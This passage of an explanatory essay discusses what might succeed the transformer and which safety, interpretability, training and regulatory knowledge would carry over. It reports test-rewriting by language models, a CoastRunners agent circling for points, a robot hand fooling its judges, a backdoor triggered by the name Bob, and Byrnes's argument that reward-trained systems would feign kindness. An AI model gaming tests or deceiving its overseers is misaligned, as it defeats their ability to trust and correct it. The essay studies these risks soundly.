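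Even the lower estimates would matter for a successor. If progress depends on the amount of research done, and research everywhere ran twice as fast as before, Alexander's three years would shrink to about 18 months. However, METR measured the pace at one company that is mostly improving transformers.

AI may help improve deep learning more than it helps the search for a successor. Anthropic describes most AI progress as a cycle of scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does very well. It says ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules,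 and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Someone looking for a successor to deep learning would not have such a clear score to aim at.

Once a promising method existed, though, AI could shorten the work of turning it into a product, much of which is programming and testing.

### What could slow a successor down

Computers can run a new algorithm, but not necessarily fast. Engineers have spent years tuning chips and code for transformers, and in 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that would run only transformers. A new method starts with untuned code, so it may look slow in early tests even if it would be faster after the same amount of work. In 2020 the researcher Sara Hooker named this problem the "hardware lottery".

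AI is making code tuning less of an obstacle. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small neural network. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Changing the chips would still take years.

A new method may also look unimpressive until someone tries it in an expensive training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design improves efficiency by 10% at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. At the price used above, the first run costs about $67 and the second about $6.7 million. A student could afford only the small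 run and might give up on the idea, but a start-up with a billion dollars could afford many large ones.

The biggest obstacle to a successor is probably that the transformer keeps improving. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for how little computing most of the 2026 Claude models needed, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same level. By the formula used earlier for IBM's Josephson project, a challenger that starts out r times as efficient and does not improve keeps its lead for ln r/ln 6 years. A threefold lead lasts 7 months, and a tenfold lead lasts about 15 months. Against silicon improving by 15% a year, a threefold lead would have lasted about 8 years.

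This overstates the difficulty, because a challenger could copy many of the improvements. Radar Digital gives an example from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. The gains came mainly from reinforcement learning, which developers could also apply to a different kind of network, whereas Josephson engineers could borrow much less from silicon.

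Some successors would also need data that nobody has collected yet. World models learn from video, ideally of ordinary tasks filmed from the point of view of the person doing them. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. Oliver Cameron, who runs one of the start-ups, compares today's world models to GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released nearly four years before ChatGPT.

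### From hand-designed features to deep networks

AI has already replaced its leading methods twice since 2012, and those changes are closer evidence about speed than the transistor is.

Until 2012, the best programs for recognising objects in photographs relied on features that researchers designed by hand, such as the directions of edges in each small patch. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network missed the right category 15.3% of the time when allowed five guesses per photograph, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2014 almost every team in the contest used deep networks.

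The change took about two years, but the method was much older. Yann LeCun had built similar networks at Bell Labs in the late 1980s, and in the 1990s banks used them to read cheques. Reading cheques was a niche use for these networks, much as hearing aids were for the transistor, but the networks took far longer to spread to other uses because they needed more labelled photographs and faster chips than anyone had in 1990.

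The inventors were academics, and large companies made most of the money. Google bought the three Toronto researchers' new company in 2013, and Nvidia, whose graphics chips had trained their network, eventually gained much more. Some earlier leaders adapted easily. A group at Oxford came third in 2012 with hand-designed features and second in 2014 with a deep network. Xerox's French laboratory, which had won in 2011 with hand-designed features, did not go on to build a major AI business.

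### From recurrent networks to transformers

The second change began inside the leading company. In late 2016 Google moved its translation service to recurrent networks, which read text in order. In June 2017 eight of its researchers published the transformer. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, had released a recurrent language model that April, and it released its first transformer language model in June 2018. By 2019 transformers led the main tests of language understanding, and Google was using one in its search engine. Google's translation service did not change until 2020, when it adopted a hybrid that used a transformer to read the text and a recurrent network to write the translation.

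Transformers took about two years to win over researchers and about three to enter large products. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that transformers' advantage over recurrent networks grows with model size, which helps explain why the companies that built the largest models benefited most.

Google invented the transformer, published it and employed the people who understood it best, but OpenAI, a newer company, overtook it. According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI worked out how to scale transformers up and sell them, while Google's two AI laboratories had to change direction to catch up. By 2023 all eight inventors had left Google, and the newsletter now places the company a distant third in the race to general AI. Google still fared much better than most tube makers, which had dropped off the list of leading semiconductor firms by 1975.

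### Reasoning training

A more recent change spread even faster. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI did not publish the method and hid most of the model's reasoning, but competitors soon released models of the same kind.

| Company | First reasoning model | Release | Weeks after o1-preview |
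|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | k0-math | 16 November 2024 (announced) | 9 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 11 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 23 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 |

Some of these companies had presumably started before September. Developers could also add reasoning training to transformer models they already had. To adopt a successor to the transformer, they would have to train a new model from scratch and usually rewrite the code that runs it, so competitors would probably need at least about half a year to follow.

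Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models improved almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and loosely links the speedup to reasoning models. The estimated turning point came five months before the release of o1-preview, so reasoning training can't be the whole cause.

### The new laboratories

Investors have put billions of dollars into companies that hope to go beyond today's language models. Most of the funding figures below come from *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Transformer and Rojas, 2026).

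| Laboratory | Founded | Leading figure | Reported funding or value | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | 2024 | Fei-Fei Li | $1 billion raised in 2026, at a value of $5 billion | World models |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Valued at $32 billion | Safe superintelligence, by an undisclosed method |
| AMI Labs | 2025 | Yann LeCun | Over $1 billion | World models that predict the results of actions |
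| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | David Silver | Over $1 billion | Learning from experience, without human examples |
| Flapping Airplanes | 2025 | Asher Spector | $1 billion raised in October 2026, at a value of $6 billion | Training with less data and computing |

Cameron's company, Odyssey, has raised $310 million for world models. Other companies have raised smaller amounts. Unreasonable Labs, co-founded by the former DeepMind researcher Yuan Cao, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to combine language models with explicit symbols. The Paris company Arlequin AI raised €28 million for an architecture that analyses relationships in very large datasets (Butcher, 2026, *France's Arlequin AI raises €28m to build alternative AI architecture*).

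Most of these companies sell little or nothing. Flapping Airplanes has a couple of dozen staff and no revenue, although its value quadrupled in nine months (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). The companies' stated aims also deserve some doubt, because in March AMI's chief executive predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

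Rojas cites one count of more than 40 research-first laboratories that had together raised over $40 billion since 2024, and another of 29 that had raised $23 billion. Both counts include companies that work mainly with existing methods, such as Thinking Machines Lab, which already has sales. The larger total is about what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year, so a billion-dollar investment would cover about nine days of that spending.

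### Would the leading laboratories simply adopt it?

Alexander expects that if present methods stop improving, the leading laboratories will spend a few months trying proposals they already know about, then resume progress. The spread of reasoning training supports this view. But quick adoption may not keep those laboratories in the lead. The tube makers also adopted the transistor almost at once, and most of them still lost their position.

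One explanation for the tube makers' decline was that managers at RCA or General Electric had many larger businesses to think about. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have this distraction, because AI models are their main business. But a laboratory can focus on AI and still pay very little attention to alternatives to transformers. Alexander expects the leaders to avoid risky new methods as long as larger transformers keep getting better, roughly as tube makers did while tube sales were rising.

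The large AI companies aren't ignoring the alternatives, however. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance that general AI still needs one or two big ideas, and his company builds world models. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. If Anthropic set aside 1% of its present computing budget for such work, it would have about $400 million a year, far more than most start-ups can spend.

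It is less certain that such a group could use the money freely. It would compete for chips with the team building the next product, whose customers are waiting. IBM's Stretch project lost scarce transistors to the 7090 for this reason. Silver had led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research for 13 years when he left to create a place where the "full ambition" of that approach could flourish. He was introducing a new company and had reason to stress what it offered, but he evidently thought he would have more freedom outside DeepMind.

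Departures are a bigger problem for today's leading AI companies than they were for tube makers. Tube makers lost fewer famous people than Bell Labs or Fairchild did. LeCun left Meta, and Sutskever left OpenAI. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started Discovery Loop with other senior people from Google, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* describes the company's aim as AI for hard problems in machine learning, science and engineering, so the company isn't clearly betting against transformers.

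Large companies can invest in startups run by their former employees. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google invested in Mirendil, whose chief executive had co-led a team at DeepMind. Alphabet's investment arm GV also backed Flapping Airplanes. A minority stake would give Google a share of the profits from a successor, but not the skill to build one. To get that skill, Google could hire people back or buy a company outright, as it did with the Toronto researchers' company in 2013.

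AT&T taught its competitors how to make transistors, and Google published the transformer. The leading AI laboratories now share much less. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. If a leading laboratory found a successor today, it would probably keep the details secret. A start-up could do the same; Safe Superintelligence, for example, has published no research.

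Secrecy did not protect OpenAI's lead with o1 for long, but competitors could see that o1 worked in a new way, so they knew what to look for. A new architecture could be harder to spot, because customers see only a model's answers, speed and price. Whoever found one might therefore stay ahead for longer than OpenAI did with reasoning training, and an established laboratory could use that time to sell models built on it to its existing customers.

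Who builds a successor may depend most on who its first customers are. American tube makers did well while the main buyers of transistors were radio makers, but fell behind when missile and computer makers wanted silicon transistors. A successor that first proved better at programming or office work would suit today's leading AI companies, which already sell to programmers and offices. One that first proved better at controlling robots could help newer companies grow, because robot makers have less reason to prefer a lab for its chatbot. Huxiu's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026) ("A hundred days after leaving big tech, they became unicorns") lists nine AI companies that reached billion-dollar valuations within six months of being founded. Only one of them, which sells robot hands, makes a profit.

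## Which knowledge about today's AI would still apply

Tube engineers' knowledge stayed useful for problems that transistors also had. Similarly, whether knowledge about today's AI would still apply if the method changed depends on which features of today's systems it relies on.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Internals of one design | Research on induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier passage and copy what followed it | The model has attention heads |
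| Training practice | Scaling laws, which predict error from the size of a model and the amount of data | Error falls smoothly as training grows |
| Specifying and testing behaviour | Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on written principles; METR's tests of AI agents | The system understands instructions and can attempt the tasks |
| Theory of learning and incentives | Work on specification gaming, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend | Training favours whatever scores well |
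| People and institutions | Outside testing organisations such as METR | Testers know who the developers are and can get access |

The theory of incentives has continued to apply after a change in AI methods, even though the older and newer systems have little in common inside. In 2016 OpenAI trained a small network to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it learned to circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. A language model that earns points for passing software tests can do something similar by rewriting the tests so that any program passes.

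### Tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network arrives at its output. They developed most of their language-model tools on transformers, and several groups have since tried these tools on other designs.

The simplest interpretability tools carried over well to Mamba and RWKV, which have no attention, in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024). One tool, steering, measures how a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) differ between examples of a behaviour and examples of the opposite, then adds that difference to the activations while the model runs. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer trained on the same text. It had little effect on sycophancy in either model.

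Paulo and colleagues also ran a test closer to a real safety problem. They trained both models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared, then looked for the right answer with a probe, a simple formula that reads information from a model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one kind of probe, trained only on easier questions without Bob, scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. A detector meant to flag when the name had triggered wrong answers scored slightly lower on Mamba, at 0.82 against 0.85. These tools need only a stack of layers that each add to a running total, which Mamba and RWKV also have.

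Some of what models learn also seems to be similar across designs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands, many of which respond to something a person can name. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small transformer and a small Mamba model, then looked for the Mamba feature that best matched each transformer feature. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two transformers that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their data, so changing the architecture made little difference. Individual neurons hardly matched. But the best matches were mostly simple features, such as punctuation marks or single words, and complex features matched less closely. Features for something like deception would presumably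 be among the complex ones.

Findings about particular mechanisms carried over less well. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to recall pairs. After reading "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and then "C", a model should answer 3. The transformers used two layers, first copying information about each letter to the number after it, then looking for the number that carried the right letter. Mamba, a state space model, retrieved the answer in one layer and relied on a short convolution, a component that mixes each token with the few before it. Without that component, Mamba never learned the task.

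The best Mamba model in this test gave the right answer a probability of about 90%, compared with nearly 100% for the transformer. Those scores alone don't show that the two models worked differently. However, *Towards Universality* found a copying mechanism in its Mamba model that resembled the transformer's, shifted by one token, so the difference may depend on the task and the training. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) also compares circuits in Mamba and a transformer, and reports a similarity of 0.78 for their activations but only 0.23 for their function.

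Hybrids matter more in practice, since some of the best open-weight models are hybrids. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) gave twelve models two-step puzzles. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model has to find Alice before it can find the ball. They copied the model's internal state from one story into another, where Alice was somewhere else, and checked which place the model named. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, attention accounted for about 95% of the step from "Alice" to her location, although only 4 of the 28 layers that combine information across tokens use attention. The recurrent layers mainly carried "Alice" forward until an attention layer could use it.

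A researcher who knows how attention retrieves facts would still understand most, but not all, of what happens in a hybrid model, which combines attention with recurrent layers. In four of seven hybrids, changing a fact in the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer shifted the answer toward the new fact, multiplying its odds by 1.3 to 2.7. An inspection that covered only attention would miss this. Kale and colleagues could not predict from a model's architecture or training whether its answer would shift. They also found that a probe could still read the name "Alice" from the model's state after the model had stopped using it, so finding information in a network doesn't prove that the information affects the answer.

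Some tools for studying transformers have to be applied to different parts of a new architecture. One technique changes a fact stored in a transformer by editing a module called an MLP. Mamba has no MLPs, so *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) had to look for other places to make the edit. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) used patching, which swaps part of one run into another, on the gates that control what Mamba writes to its memory. It traced some retrieval failures to gates that take too many layers to pick out the relevant text when the question is far from the answer. Transformers have no such gates, so researchers had to find this explanation from scratch, but they already had the method.

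Text diffusion models required more changes. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had to decide whether to train sparse autoencoders on the blanks or on the words already filled in, and how to steer a model that revises its text over many rounds. Steering often worked better than in ordinary models. On a score that combines strength of effect with fluency, the diffusion model Dream beat a comparable Qwen model at five of the six depths tested, and in the deepest layer Dream scored 0.38 and Qwen −0.02. This may be partly because the researchers could push Dream in the same direction in each of 30 rounds.

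The experiments suggest that interpretability methods would still work on models without attention, though many specific findings would need to be checked again. All the models tested are still layered networks trained by deep learning, so the experiments provide no evidence about a successor to deep learning.

### Training recipes

Scaling laws let developers predict a model's error before paying to train it. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared transformers with xLSTM, a design without attention, in 672 training runs. They fitted the same formula to both:

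L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L is the error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the runs.

The formula worked for both designs, but the best settings differed. For the same amount of computing, the best xLSTM had more parameters than the best transformer and trained on about as many tokens. A developer who applied the transformer's ratio of about 22 tokens per parameter would therefore make the xLSTM too small. The best size for a transformer also shrinks as texts get longer, because attention takes up more of the computing, while the best size for an xLSTM hardly changes. Beck and colleagues found that xLSTM consistently had lower error than the transformer for the same amount of computing, though several of them work for NXAI, the company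 that develops xLSTM.

The closest comparison of complete training recipes is *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo Hybrid* replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the institute's 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with a form of linear attention. It kept most of the training procedure, changing a few settings such as the number of heads. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with 49% fewer training tokens, so by this measure a recipe developed for transformers worked even better on a hybrid. The hybrid was worse at programming after the first stage of training (17.1 against 19.6) but slightly better after the second (32.9 against 32.1). The second stage was not perfectly controlled, because the hybrid used somewhat different data and larger batches.

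The hybrid did better without one part of Olmo 3's recipe. To prepare Olmo 3 for long texts, its developers had used YaRN, a method that rescales the signals marking each token's position. With YaRN, the hybrid scored 76.9 on RULER, the test of long texts, at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. With no position signals at all, the hybrid scored 85.0. Merrill and colleagues think removing the signals suits hybrids because their linear-attention layers already keep track of order. YaRN still worked in the new design but was no longer needed, like the output transformer in early transistor amplifiers.

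Engineers have also adapted the rules for scaling up a model. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation*, a 2025 paper on hybrids, combines existing rules for making networks wider and deeper and applies them to several designs. Such rules save money because developers can tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

### Human preferences and written principles

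To train a model on human preferences, developers ask people to compare pairs of outputs. A second network learns to predict which output people prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to produce outputs that this network rates highly. In constitutional AI, a model makes many of the comparisons itself, following written principles.

Preference training is older than today's language models. In 2017 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train small networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Within five years OpenAI was using the method to make language models follow instructions. A simulated robot hand trained this way learned to hover between an object and the camera, which made people think it had grasped the object. This fault carried over to language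 models, which can learn to give answers that look right to the person judging them.

The method should therefore work on most successors to the transformer. Merrill and colleagues applied Olmo 3's later training to their hybrid as a proof of concept, and companies already sell hybrids as chat assistants. But this is weaker evidence than the scaling studies, because it shows only that developers can use the same procedure. It doesn't show that two designs given the same training would behave alike in situations the training didn't cover.

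Written principles require more of a system, because it has to understand them. A language model has learned what "honest" means from millions of examples before anyone gives it a principle about honesty. A world model trained only on video would not have learned this, so its developers would have to turn each principle into something the system could measure, or add a language model to interpret the principles.

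### Behavioural tests and written reasoning

Behavioural tests need only a system's inputs and outputs, so they should carry over better than any method that depends on its internals. METR could give the same programming task to a transformer, a hybrid or something new, as long as the system could read the task and use a computer.

Old test results, however, would not carry over. Years of good behaviour by transformers would be little evidence of how a successor that learned in another way would behave, just as the record of undersea cable tubes could not show how long a transistor would last. Two systems could even get equal scores on the same tests while working differently, as nearly happened in the pair-recall experiment, and such systems may fail in different situations.

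Tests before release are also useful only to the extent that the system stays much the same afterward, which is roughly what happens while developers keep a model's weights fixed. If a successor kept learning from its work, the results would apply only to the system as it was when tested, and testers would have to repeat the tests for as long as it was in use.

Developers can also check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works only while models do their reasoning in text.

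### Would safety work on present models last?

In a 2016 essay, Christiano argued for working on what he called "prosaic" AI, meaning very capable AI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He thought larger versions of known methods might be enough. If so, such AI could arrive soon and leave little time to prepare, which made the work urgent. The work was also practical, because researchers already had the methods and could study their faults. And if nobody could make such systems safe, it would be better to learn that early.

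Others have since added to the case. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed practising supervision on existing models that knew more about some subjects than their supervisors did. Scott Alexander has argued that a successor would probably share most of its ancestry with today's models, which implies that much of today's safety work would apply to it.

Steven Byrnes disagrees, because he expects a successor that resembles the brain. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that language models are fairly well behaved mainly because they learn by imitating people. A model trained on kind replies learns to produce kind replies, with no further goal. People don't learn this way. Seeing someone queue for ice cream teaches you how to get ice cream, but doesn't make you want to queue unless you want ice cream or want to fit in.

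On this view, preference training only has to choose among kinds of behaviour that a language model already has. Byrnes illustrates this with invented numbers. An untrained network might produce a correct proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, which learning from text raises to 0.1% and later training raises to 30%. Learning from text therefore accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten in the total improvement.

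A brain-like system would get all its goals from a reward function, which is code that specifies which outcomes count as good. Byrnes expects the system to follow what the code rewards, even if the programmer meant something else. He thinks replacing the code with a network trained on human judgments would not help, because the same rewards fit both "don't do bad things" and "don't get caught", and he expects a capable system to learn the second. He therefore thinks such a system would, by default, pretend to be kind until it had a chance to do better for itself.

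He also doubts that weaker AI systems could supervise it. Suppose a system has spent six months planning a new company. A supervisor that checks one decision in a thousand can't tell whether that decision is sensible without learning most of what the system learned in those months, and the supervisor's own goals may change as it learns.

Defenders of prosaic work can answer that nobody has built the system Byrnes describes, so nobody can test his claims about it. They can also question his assumption that it would not imitate people. Human writing is a readily available source of knowledge, and a company with a powerful new learning algorithm would have good reason to train it on text as well. On supervision, they can point out that human auditors check companies without repeating all their work, although auditors do miss fraud.

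Byrnes replies that "machine learning" is a very broad category, and that two methods within it can differ enormously in how safe they are. He thinks the successor he has in mind would have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games by playing them, than with a language model. He doesn't consider the safety problem hopeless, because programmers would get to write the reward function. He guesses that the human brain's equivalent of a reward function for compassion and following norms would take only dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what those lines are.

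The 2017 robots give some support to each side. They learned from human judgments without any human behaviour to imitate, which suggests that preference training can do more than choose among existing habits. But the robot hand fooled its judges, as Byrnes expects a more capable system to do.

Even if Byrnes's theory of the brain is wrong, his argument would apply to any powerful system that learned mostly from rewards and little from people, which is close to what David Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build. It also applies partly to language models. Byrnes says that reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming rewards success by any means, and that his concern about language models should grow as developers use more of it. Research on why today's models cheat on their tests would therefore be useful whichever side is right. Methods that depend on models imitating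 people are most at risk of no longer applying.

The transfer experiments favour Christiano's view if the successor is a hybrid or otherwise replaces the transformer. Byrnes's argument would be much stronger for a successor that wasn't trained on human text, even if it still used deep learning. How much of today's safety work would still apply may depend more on what the successor learns from than on whether it uses attention.

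### Rules that name a method

Some laws identify powerful AI by how much computing went into training it. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing it for serious dangers. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

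The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to check, and a developer can estimate it in advance, but it is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. Epoch AI estimates that developers need one-sixth as much computing each year to reach the same level. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they may already fall below California's threshold, depending on how the operations are counted.

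A more efficient successor could fall below both thresholds. The computation in a human lifetime, roughly estimated at 3 × 10²³ operations, is about a thirtieth of the European threshold and a three-hundredth of the Californian one. Both laws allow for some adjustment, but someone would have to notice the new system first. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and California requires a state agency to review the definitions in its law every year from 2027.

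Definitions can also depend on what a model produces. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A world model that only controlled robots would not fit that description, however capable it was. Other parts of the AI Act depend on how a system is used, so rules such as those for screening job applicants would apply to a successor as much as to a transformer.

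The leading companies' policies mostly refer to a model's abilities. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of ability in biology, cybersecurity and improving AI, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. These levels would still make sense for a new method, but deciding when to test for them would be harder. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing adjusted for better algorithms. Applying that rule to a new method would require scaling studies like the one on xLSTM.

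IBM's 1957 policy against tubes in new products named the device it was meant to eliminate. A safety rule has less reason to name a method, but rules based on an AI's abilities need testers who can measure those abilities and developers who give the testers access. Testers have built those skills, along with relationships with a few large companies. IBM retrained 28 engineers in nine weeks, and testers could probably learn a new kind of AI about as quickly. Access could be a bigger problem. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming computer might be enough to train a successor, tens of thousands of groups could build one, and testers would not know most of them.
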